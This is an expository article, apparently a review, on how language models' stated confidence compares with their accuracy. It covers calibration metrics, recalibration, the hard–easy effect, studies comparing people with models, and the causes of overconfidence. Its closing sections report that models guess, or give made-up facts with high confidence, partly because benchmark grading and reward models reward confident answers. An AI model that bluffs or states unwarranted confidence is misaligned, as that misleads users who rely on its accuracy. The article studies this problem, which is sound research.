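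However, model A's advantage depends on the user knowing its past results. A new user who took 85% at face value would expect 51 of those 60 answers to be right, but none are. For that user, model B is the safer source because its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration uses answers already marked right or wrong to correct a model's stated percentages. Model A's marked answers would all be right at 95% confidence and all be wrong at 85%. A rule that changes 95% to 100% and 85% to 0% would reduce the gap, the calibration error and the Brier score to zero. The model would still get only 40 answers right, but users would know which ones.

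Recalibration cannot improve model B's Brier score. A correction rule uses only the stated percentage, and because model B always states 40%, the rule must give every answer the same replacement. Yates showed that a forecaster who always states *c* has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)², where *p* is the fraction of answers that are correct. This score is lowest when *c* equals *p*, and model B already states that value. Improving its score would require new information about individual answers, such as how often the model gives the same answer when asked again.

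*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) offers the rule of thumb that a model that answers well but monitors itself poorly "needs recalibration, not retraining". This holds only if poor monitoring means stating the wrong overall level of confidence, as model A does. If the model's confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, recalibration cannot add that information.

Most models fall somewhere between A and B. In the ten-answer example, different corrections would give these Brier scores:

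| Confidence used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As stated | 0.450 |
| 40% for every answer | 0.240 |
| Stated confidence minus 47.5 points | 0.224 |
| Actual accuracy at each stated level (67%, 33% or 25%) | 0.208 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from removing the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Compared with stating 40% every time, the model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones adds only 0.016 to 0.032. The 0.032 figure is inflated because the correction was learned from and tested on the same ten answers, so a fair test would need separate questions.

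Learning a correction takes a lot of data. When accuracy is near 40%, about 370 marked answers are needed to estimate the average shift needed to within about five percentage points either way, at the usual 95% level. Correcting each confidence level separately would take roughly as many answers at every level.

The marked questions must also resemble those the model will face later. Suppose the 47.5-point reduction learned from the example's questions were applied to an easier set, where the model still stated 87.5% on average but got 80% right. The corrected confidence would average 40%, so the model would go from being overconfident by 7.5 points to being underconfident by 40, though its AUROC would not change. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, cites earlier evidence that a model's assessment of itself can also become less informative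 on unfamiliar kinds of question. In that case, both the level of its confidence and its ranking of answers would get worse, and an old correction would not fix either.

### Bunching near 100%

Recalibration can't separate answers that have the same stated confidence, and models tend to repeat a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% for 68.4% of its answers, and about 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95%, which it did for 42.1% of its answers, and about 85% of those were right.

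Bunching weakens discrimination by creating ties. If the model in the ten-answer example became ten points more confident on every answer, the 80s would become 90s, but the 90s and 95s would all stop at 100%. Three right answers and three wrong ones would then tie at 100%. The gap would grow from 47.5 to 56 points, *r* would fall from 0.32 to 0.25, and AUROC would fall from 0.69 to 0.63. Adding a constant leaves discrimination unchanged only if no percentage hits the end of the scale. Rounding also weakens discrimination when it merges percentages that had separated right answers from wrong ones.

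When a model states maximum confidence for almost every answer, its confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and states 100% confidence for every answer except three, which are all wrong. The other 37 wrong answers have the same stated confidence as the right ones, so the AUROC is only 0.54. Gamma would be 1 because it ignores ties, which makes it a poor choice for models that repeat the same number.

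*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, gave near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, although it was right 57.2% of the time. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. A measure of uncertainty based on the probabilities of its first word reached 0.701, and simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity reached up to 0.837. The model therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were right that its stated confidence did not reflect.

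A model that mostly repeats a few confidence values can still separate its correct answers from its mistakes if it uses the lower values mainly for the mistakes. In Dai and Wang's tests, GPT-5.2 had an AUROC of 0.88 even though three confidence values accounted for 85% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar accuracy (78%, against 81% for GPT-5.2) but relied more heavily on a single value, and its AUROC was 0.79.

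### Comparing people with chatbots

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, measured both overconfidence and discrimination in people and chatbots. Their paper, published in the journal *Memory & Cognition*, reports five studies:

- **American football:** 502 people predicted the results of a week's games during a ten-week period. ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard made predictions once a week.
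- **Oscars:** 106 people predicted the winners in nine categories. ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra did so 15 times each.
- **Sketches:** 164 people guessed what 20 quick drawings showed, as in the game Pictionary. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash played 30 times each.
- **Trivia:** 110 people answered 22 questions that were hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. Four chatbots took the test 100 times each.
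- **University life:** 110 people answered 30 questions about one unnamed university, using data that was not online. Four chatbots again took the test 100 times each.

Participants gave a confidence percentage for every answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. Cash and colleagues measured what they call absolute accuracy by comparing this estimate with the actual total. This shows how much participants overestimated their whole score, which can differ from a gap based on individual percentages. Cash and colleagues measured relative accuracy by calculating AUROC from the individual percentages. The table gives results from the sketches and the trivia, with the overestimate converted to percentage points.

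| Task and participant | Number right | Estimate afterwards | Overestimate (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20): people | 12.38 | 12.87 | +2 | 0.79 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 16.07 | +18 | 0.76 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 14.40 | +67 | 0.74 |
| Trivia (22): people | 11.52 | 9.69 | −8 | 0.50 |
| Trivia: ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.21 | +15 | 0.57 |
| Trivia: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 16.47 | +30 | 0.62 |
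| Trivia: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.16 | 15.06 | −5 | 0.65 |
| Trivia: Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.16 | 13.69 | +2 | 0.48 |

On the sketches, Gemini got fewer than one in twenty right but estimated that it had got 72% right. Its confidence still separated its correct guesses from its wrong ones about as well as people's confidence did for theirs, with no significant difference in AUROC. This makes Gemini close to a real example of model A, but the evidence is thin. It made only about 28 correct guesses out of 600, 11 of its 30 runs had none, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC ran from 0.62 to 0.85.

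On the trivia questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku had the smallest overestimate, but its confidence was no better than chance at picking out right answers. Gemini had the largest overestimate and the second-best AUROC. For the Oscars, Gemini's average estimate equaled its average score (6.13 out of 9), but its AUROC was 0.58, while ChatGPT overestimated slightly and had an AUROC of 0.75. On the questions about university life, no model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well. Every AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.58, although the overestimates ranged from 3 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 22 for ChatGPT-4o.

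Pooling affected these results too. People's AUROC for football predictions was 0.52 when Cash and colleagues pooled everyone's predictions, but 0.62 when they calculated it for each person and took the average. One person's 70% may express as much certainty as another's 90%, but pooling treats them as different levels of certainty. The researchers nevertheless gave more weight to the pooled figures, because each person had made too few predictions for a reliable AUROC.

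The chatbots' AUROC was better than people's in 10 comparisons, similar in 14 and worse in 4. The repeated runs used the same questions and tended to produce similar answers, so 100 runs are much weaker evidence than 100 people. The chatbots date from 2023 to early 2025.

### Bias and sensitivity

Psychologists call the ability to judge one's own thinking metacognition. Fleming and Lau divide it into bias, the overall level of confidence, and sensitivity, or discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When people state confidence as a probability, researchers can compare it with accuracy, so the overconfidence gap measures bias.

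Fleming and Lau warn that *r* and gamma can mix bias with how well confidence tracks accuracy. Many psychology experiments allow only "high" or "low" confidence, so a bolder person says "high" more often. If the model in the ten-answer example had to choose between "high" and "low", *r* would be 0.36 with a cut-off of 95% and 0.25 with a cut-off of 90%, although its underlying judgement would be the same. Fleming and Lau recommend AUROC over *r* and gamma because, with a full range of ratings, it is in theory unaffected by bias.

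Another weakness of AUROC is that it tends to be higher on tasks people are good at. Someone who is purely guessing between two options cannot know which guesses were lucky. Psychologists allow for this with a measure called meta-*d*′. For a task with two options, *d*′ measures how well a person tells them apart, and meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. If meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′ is 1, the person's confidence used all the information behind the answers, while a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of it was lost.

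Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, checked 17 measures against data from six large experiments on people and found problems with all of them. The measures depended only weakly on bias, but many depended strongly on task performance. In practice, differences in accuracy are therefore more likely than differences in bias to distort a comparison of *r* or AUROC between two models.

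Several studies in 2026 applied these ideas to language models. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 at least 10,000 trials on each of three two-choice tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed the word "the". The ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ was above 0.5 but below 1 in every case, so all three models' confidence was informative about whether their answers were correct, but didn't use all the information available to them. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's *d*′ was more than twice that of the other models, so a higher AUROC there could reflect its greater skill at the task.

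This method is hard to apply to open questions, which have no fixed pair of options. Cacioli used the ratio on trivia in an earlier version of the paper, then dropped it. Without two options, both halves of the ratio come from the same table of confidence against correctness, which forces the result close to 1. The same problem seems to affect Dai and Wang's results, because they calculate both halves from such a table. They found that every model had a slightly higher ratio with a confidence scale from 0 to 20 than with one from 0 to 100 (for example, 0.95 instead of 0.92 for GPT-5.2), but these gains may not mean better discrimination.

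Cacioli's replacement measures how much a confidence signal reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. The study used word probability, not stated confidence, as the signal and covered four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An earlier version reported that ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. This was partly because the scoring program failed to recognise right answers inside longer sentences, and so missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After a correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on one set of questions and was zero on another. Marking errors can therefore distort measures of discrimination as badly as they distort the gap.

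*System Switch* (2026) avoided the problem of unequal accuracy by comparing five models that answered 54% to 60% of the same questions correctly. Their AUROCs still ranged from 0.60 to 0.89. The two most accurate models had the lowest AUROCs, and the best-calibrated models ranked in the middle. These figures again come from the models' internal probabilities, but they show that accuracy and calibration may be poor guides to how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

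On one medical task, a model was underconfident overall but seriously overconfident on one kind of case. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, had a small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, read invented case descriptions and decide whether a patient's symptoms suggested Alzheimer's disease or depression. In the 108 trials that had a correct answer, the model was right 93.5% of the time and 78.4% confident on average, an underconfidence gap of 15 points. Its AUROC was 0.876. But when moderate evidence for Alzheimer's came with conflicting signs, accuracy fell to 44.4% and confidence only to 72.8%, an overconfidence gap of 28 points. In this small pilot, the model made only seven mistakes, and the 28-point gap comes from three case descriptions, each presented in three ways.

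Recent models have improved on both bias and sensitivity in at least one task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested one group of models in June and another in July. It measured the gap as mean confidence minus balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on real and on generated portraits. Most of the June models were overconfident, by as much as 29 points for Llama 4 Maverick, and most were hardly more confident on right answers than on wrong ones. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had a gap of 0.1 points and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7. The July group also included the model whose confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 had a slightly better Brier score than GPT-5.6 Sol (0.070 against 0.073) despite its larger gap, because a gap of 5.7 points, when squared, adds only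 about 0.003 to the score.

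## How the difficulty of the questions changes the gap

A model has no single overconfidence gap, because the gap also depends on the questions. Suppose a model's mean confidence on any test is 60% plus 0.3 times its accuracy. Its gap is then 60 points minus 0.7 times its accuracy:

| Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | +46 |
| 50% | 75% | +25 |
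| 90% | 87% | −3 |

The model uses the same rule to report confidence on all three tests, but a researcher would call it very overconfident after using only the hardest test and slightly underconfident after using only the easiest. The gap would also disappear if the model's accuracy on a fixed test rose from 20% to 90%, even though its confidence would track difficulty no better than before.

When overconfidence shrinks or becomes underconfidence as questions get easier, psychologists call the pattern the hard–easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described it in people in 1977. On questions with two options, people were overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident when they got more right.

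A real model's confidence can respond even less to difficulty than the example model's does. Michael and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right 93% of the time and 79% confident on reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. On logic questions from the law school admission test, it was right only 36% of the time but 86% confident, so the gap went from −14 to +50 points.

### Eleven models on six sets of questions

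Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing in advance to a set of analyses. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six were ordinary chat models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 3.

Across all the questions, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time, a gap of 9 points. The table shows these figures for each question set. Its averages weight the 11 models equally, and each gap is calculated before rounding.

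| Question set | Task | Accuracy (%) | Mean stated confidence (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 96.2 | 91.0 | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN | Questions on a reading passage | 94.4 | 82.0 | −12.4 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0 | 92.4 | +10.5 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 58.6 | 84.0 | +25.5 |
| LifeEval | Guessing ages at death | 53.4 | 60.6 | +7.2 |
| HaluEval | Judging answers supplied by the researchers | 52.1 | 68.9 | +16.8 |

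Counting the six sets equally gives 80% confidence and 73% accuracy, so even the headline gap depends on how much weight each set receives.

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and most overconfident on the logic puzzles, but the sets differ in more than difficulty. HaluEval doesn't fit the comparison because the models judged whether a given answer was right instead of answering the questions themselves. The 52.1% is the share of the supplied answers that were right, so a model that recognised every false answer would still have an "accuracy" of 52.1%.

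The average for the logic puzzles also combines two distinct groups of models. Four models got 95% to 97% of the puzzles right. Three of them had gaps of 1 to 5 points, and the fourth, o3, was underconfident by 15 points. The other seven models got 29% to 45% right and had gaps of 26 to 55 points. The puzzles were easy for some models and hard for others, so a question set has no single level of difficulty either.

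Michael and colleagues say they did not plan their comparison across question sets in advance, but a separate comparison supports its result. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) measured the gap for 12 models on a standard and a hard subset of tasks. Every model's gap was larger on the hard subset, by 12 to 40 points. The Claude model's gap rose from −2.5 points (slight underconfidence) to 19.6, and the GPT model's rose from 10.8 to 37.2.

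Models trained to state calibrated confidence can still have large gaps on hard questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one such training method and found gaps of 23.0 points on a hard mathematics test, 29.1 on a reasoning test and 52.4 on a set of factual questions. The reasoning and factual questions also differed from the training questions, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

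### LifeEval: changing only the difficulty

Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, a model might guess that an American man who has reached 25 will die at 78, and give a 35% chance that this guess is within five years.

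The researchers calculate each guess's true chance of being right from US Social Security life tables, which give the probability of dying at each age, rather than checking the guess against an actual death. For every age within the allowed range, they multiply the chance of living to that age by the chance of dying at it, then add the products. They originally planned to mark each guess right or wrong.

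| Allowed error | Mean stated confidence | True chance of success | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 |

The models adjusted their stated confidence for difficulty, but not enough. Between these two cases, the true chance of success rose by 82 percentage points but stated confidence rose by only 46, or about 0.56 points for each point of true probability.

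There is a large difference between the reasoning models and the chat models that is not visible in the averages. The mean correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of success was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Because LifeEval compares confidence with the true chance of success, these figures are not comparable with correlations between confidence and whether each answer was right.

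A high correlation doesn't guarantee that confidence changes by the right amount, so Michael and colleagues also measured how steeply each model's gap rose with difficulty, which they defined as 1 minus the chance of success with the best possible guess. A slope near 0 means confidence falls about as fast as the chance of success, while a slope near 1 means it hardly changes. The average slope was 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. Its confidence averaged 80% and was almost the same whether its answer had to be within one year or twenty years of the correct one.

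Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memorising the life tables, which are public. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for specific values from the tables. It reported strong evidence of them in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of replies from o3, but in none from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3. When the researchers kept only replies with no sign of the tables, the chat models' average slope was almost unchanged at 0.728. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had too few replies left (35 to 45 each) to show how they would do without the tables. The two Claude reasoning models provide better evidence, because they rarely quoted specific values and still had slopes of only 0.18 and 0.26 in the remaining replies.

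Difficulty is also unusually easy to judge in LifeEval, because a one-year range is obviously harder to hit than a twenty-year range. With most questions, a model has to estimate the difficulty itself. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment using a graduate economics exam, found that models' own difficulty ratings poorly predicted whether they would succeed.

### The dispute over overconfidence in people

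Psychologists have disagreed for decades about what the hard–easy effect shows. Some saw people's overconfidence as a sign of a real bias, such as a habit of recalling only the evidence that supports their answers. Others argued that much of the overconfidence came from how the questions were chosen and from random error.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed people's overconfidence to the choice of questions. In their theory, someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger looks for a clue, such as whether only one of them has a football team in the top league. Among large West German cities, the one with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. Someone who had learned this from experience would be about 91% confident and right about 91% of the time. But quiz writers like questions on which the usual clues mislead, such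 as whether New York or Rome is farther north. The answer is Rome, and almost everyone gets it wrong. A quiz full of such questions lowers people's accuracy without lowering their confidence.

To test the theory, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. The students were 66.7% confident and right 52.9% of the time, a gap of 13.8 points. The students also answered 300 questions comparing the populations of cities that the researchers had picked at random from all West German cities with more than 100,000 people. On these questions, their gap was close to zero.

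After each block of 50 questions, the students estimated how many they had got right. For the general-knowledge questions, the estimates were about one too low on average, though the students' percentages were too high. For the city questions, where the percentages were about right, the estimates were about nine too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted this difference, arguing that people judge a single answer by what they know of the subject but judge a total by how they usually do on quizzes.

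Critics, including the psychologists Griffin and Tversky, replied that the city questions were easier. Students got 72% of them right, so the hard–easy effect alone could explain the smaller gap. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tested this objection by reviewing 95 results from sets of selected questions and 35 from randomly sampled ones. Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so the gaps were 9 points and 1 point. They then compared only hard sets, on which people got 65% right. The gap was 10 points for selected questions and 5 for random ones, so selection mattered even at equal difficulty, but people were still somewhat overconfident on the random questions.

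Random error can produce apparent overconfidence too. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that the same judgements can look overconfident or underconfident depending on how researchers sort them. Suppose people judge their chances perfectly but report them with some random error. If researchers sort the answers by stated confidence, the most confident group includes answers that the error pushed upward, so its accuracy is lower than its confidence. If they sort by the true chance of being right, average confidence in near-certain answers is too low, because error at the top of the scale can only lower the reported confidence. Both patterns are examples of regression to the mean, in which cases that are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on another that is imperfectly related to it.

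Juslin and colleagues described two further problems. The 50–100% scale used for questions with two options limits the possible gap, which raises the gap on hard sets and lowers it on easy ones. Chance also affects accuracy and the gap together. Suppose someone is always 75% confident and has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly. If they happen to get 80% right on one test and 70% on another, their gaps will be −5 and +5 points. By chance alone, the second test will seem harder and the person will seem more overconfident on it.

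Juslin and colleagues split each set of questions in two to remove the effect of chance, measuring accuracy on one half and the gap on the other. They applied this and a correction for the ends of the scale to 17 random samples of questions from their own laboratory. Before any correction, the gap grew by 0.63 points for each point that accuracy fell. Either correction alone reduced this to about 0.4, and both together to 0.20, which was not significantly different from zero. They warned that each correction relies on assumptions and that errors could build up when the two are combined.

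Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when the effect appears. Across a series of tests, it appears if and only if:

*r* × standard deviation of mean confidence < standard deviation of accuracy

Here *r* is the correlation between mean confidence and accuracy across the tests. The condition holds exactly when mean confidence rises by less than one point, on average, for each point of accuracy. Almost everyone meets this condition, including someone who answers at random and a perfectly calibrated person on short tests, where luck moves accuracy up and down. Merkle concluded that researchers cannot use the presence of the effect to distinguish one person from another or to support any particular explanation of confidence.

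In a review of the debate, Harvey (1997) questioned whether overconfidence was a product of the method. He noted that some overconfidence remained after researchers had corrected the selection of questions. He also argued that those who attributed overconfidence to random error were using "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain.

### Which explanations apply to models

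Random variation in measured accuracy explains little of the effect in models. LifeEval avoids this variation by using exact probabilities. LSAT-AR, the smallest of the other sets, has 86 questions, and chance typically moves a model's accuracy on it by about five points. The gaps on that set are 26 to 55 points, much too large to be due to chance.

Random reporting error is also a weak explanation. Michael and colleagues ran every model except o3 at a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose the most probable text at each step, so its replies vary little between runs. Chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their LifeEval replies, but rounding to the nearest 5% changes a percentage by at most 2.5 points.

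The limits of the scale may also widen the gap on hard questions. When the true chance of success is 9.6%, stated confidence can be too low by at most 9.6 points but too high by as much as 90, so even random errors would raise the average. Near the middle of the scale, there is about as much room for error in either direction. The chat models' average chance of success on LifeEval was near the middle, at 52.8%, but their average confidence was 66.5%, a gap of 13.7 points. On the same questions, the reasoning models had almost no gap, with 53.5% confidence and a 54.2% chance of success. The chat models therefore seem to have two separate problems: their confidence responds too weakly to difficulty, and it is too high overall.

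Regression to the mean can explain why stated confidence responds weakly to difficulty, and Michael and colleagues consider it the simplest explanation of the hard–easy effect. But it describes the pattern without identifying a cause inside the model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) points to a possible cause. It traced inflated confidence to a small group of components that respond to the answer a model has selected, largely regardless of whether that answer is right. If these components determine most of the stated percentage, confidence will barely fall when questions get harder.

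The criticism about selected questions applies strongly to models, because developers often want tests that current models fail. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, consists of questions chosen for their difficulty. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If a test maker keeps the 30 questions it got wrong and only 10 of the others, the model's accuracy on the test will be 25%, and selection alone will have produced a gap of 45 points.

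Selecting tricky questions cannot fully explain the hard–easy effect, since LifeEval also produces it while covering a range of ages and error limits without searching for tricky cases. But selection still limits what a gap on a deliberately hard test can show about ordinary use. A random sample of the questions people ask would be a better guide, although the full set of those questions is much harder to define than a list of German cities.

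### What a fair comparison requires

The same questions can be harder for one model than for another, as the logic puzzles showed. If one model gets 40% right and the other 95%, the difference between their gaps reflects both their abilities and how they report confidence. Comparing models with similar accuracy largely removes this problem.

In the study by Michael and colleagues, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly equal accuracy on four question sets:

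| Question set | Accuracy: o3 (%) | Accuracy: Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Gap: o3 (points) | Gap: Gemini 2.5 Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | 96.5 | 96.5 | −15.0 | +1.5 |
| SciQ | 98.1 | 97.6 | −15.4 | −2.2 |
| SAT-EN | 97.7 | 98.8 | −22.1 | −6.1 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 84.9 | −3.5 | +14.5 |

Gemini's gap was 13 to 18 points higher on all four sets in the table. Since the two models were about equally accurate, this is good evidence that Gemini states higher confidence on these kinds of questions. On LifeEval, however, both models' gaps were within half a point of zero. The four sets in the table were fairly easy for both models, so the comparison doesn't show which would be more overconfident on hard questions.

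A comparison of models needs several levels of difficulty, and it should report how quickly the gap changes between them as well as its average. On LifeEval, GPT-4o had a smaller average gap than Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.2 points against 9.8), but its gap rose much more steeply with difficulty (a slope of 0.604 against 0.192). According to the fitted lines, a harder version of LifeEval would reverse the ranking. On questions where even the best guess has only a 10% chance of success, GPT-4o would be overconfident by about 33 points and Gemini by about 19. Where the best guess has a 90% chance, GPT-4o would be underconfident by about 15 points and Gemini overconfident by about 3.

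Researchers also need to measure difficulty separately from the gap. If they classify the questions a model got wrong as hard, the model is bound to look overconfident on them. They can avoid this by splitting the questions in half, as Juslin and colleagues did, or by setting the difficulty in advance, as in LifeEval.

### Comparisons between people and models

People also differ in accuracy, and their overconfidence changes with difficulty, so comparing them with models requires accounting for both. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) generated reasoning problems with known answers and found that five models overestimated their chance of being right by between 20% and 60%. People were about as accurate as the more advanced models but far less overconfident. People and models were similarly biased on answers they gave with certainty,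 but the models' bias grew sharply relative to people's when confidence was lower.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) also found that models adjusted their confidence too little for difficulty. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, the confidence of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B changed less with the difficulty of the questions than people's did. In the sketch-guessing study by Cash and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 and people also had similar accuracy, but ChatGPT-4 overestimated its score far more. All these comparisons use models from 2025 or earlier, and the low slopes of reasoning models on LifeEval suggest that newer models may do better.

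It is also unclear whether a person's overconfidence on one task predicts their overconfidence on another. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) report substantial evidence of a stable trait, which they call core overconfidence, shared by overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. Don Moore, a psychologist who worked on both LifeEval and the three-part division of overconfidence, told the Center for Open Science that his study with two colleagues did not support such a trait. If people's overconfidence varies widely between tasks, comparing them with models on one task will do little to predict how they compare on another.

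Moore has designed two studies comparing people with models. In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, Moore (2026) plans to ask both to assign a probability to each of a range of possibilities. A person or model whose answer is more tightly concentrated than the true distribution is too certain. In the later study, *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* on the Social Science Prediction Platform, people and models guessed how others had answered survey questions, as in the television game *Family Feud*, then estimated their own scores and other participants'. This lets Moore measure overestimation, overplacement and overprecision separately. The platform collected forecasts of the results until 30 November 2026, but neither study's page includes any findings.

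## Why models state too much confidence, and what the remedies change

Hard questions explain only part of the gap, since the chat models tested on LifeEval were also too confident on average. Researchers have looked for the cause of this general overconfidence in post-training, in how benchmarks award points, and in how models process text that appears to be their own.

### Post-training

Some developers release a model both before and after post-training, so the two versions can be compared directly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested both versions of six open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The researchers measured a model's confidence in each of a question's four options by the probability it gave to the option's letter and, separately, by the percentage it stated when asked about that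 option. They tested the post-trained versions both on plain text and in the chat format, which marks some text as the user's turn and some as the assistant's. The table shows the expected calibration error averaged over the six models.

| Version of the model | Error of letter probabilities | Error of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.062 | 0.393 |
| After, plain text | 0.193 | 0.548 |
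| After, chat format | 0.220 | 0.608 |

For every model, both errors were higher in the last row than in the first, and post-training contributed more to the increase than the chat format did. But stated percentages were already poorly calibrated before post-training, so post-training cannot be the only cause. The paper cites an earlier suggestion that models imitate how people express certainty.

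The paper reports calibration error but not the gap or AUROC. For letter probabilities, the gap over all four options would be close to zero however badly calibrated the model is. The probabilities add up to about 100% and one option in four is right, so mean confidence and accuracy are both about 25%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why word probabilities tend to be calibrated before post-training. In this first stage, the training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real text. Take all the outputs to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Suppose the model gives them a total probability of *m*, while they make up a share *a* of real text. Now multiply each of their probabilities by a factor *s*, and rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. The average penalty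 becomes:

penalty = constant − *a* × log *s* + log(1 − *m* + *m* × *s*)

At *s* = 1, the slope of this curve is *m* − *a*. If the model gives its most likely outputs too much probability, *m* is larger than *a*, and a slightly smaller *s* would reduce the penalty. Once training has reached a minimum, *m* and *a* should therefore be equal.

Post-training often replaces this penalty with a different goal. Developers use human ratings to train a reward model, which predicts which replies people will prefer, and then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites work by Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often favoured confident replies whether or not they were right. An assistant trained with such a reward model would learn to sound confident.

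### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues find another cause in how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine graded answers this way. The exception, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", but it might give more to a fair answer containing made-up facts.

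Models sometimes guess when they should decline to answer. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

They propose that each question should state a confidence target *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. An answer with probability *c* of being right would then be worth, on average:

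*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The expected score is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right gains 0.5 points on average, while one with an 80% chance loses a point on average.

Kalai and colleagues' argument explains why models guess, but it explains less well why they state 95% confidence in a guess. Ordinary grading ignores stated confidence, so a wrong answer gets the same score at 10% confidence as at 99%. Guessing lowers accuracy on the questions a model attempts, but it widens the gap only if stated confidence doesn't fall by as much. Kalai and colleagues did not measure stated confidence. Their argument shows that developers who train for benchmark scores have no incentive to make models report low confidence accurately, but it doesn't show that those developers reward high confidence.

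### Greater confidence in text presented as the model's own

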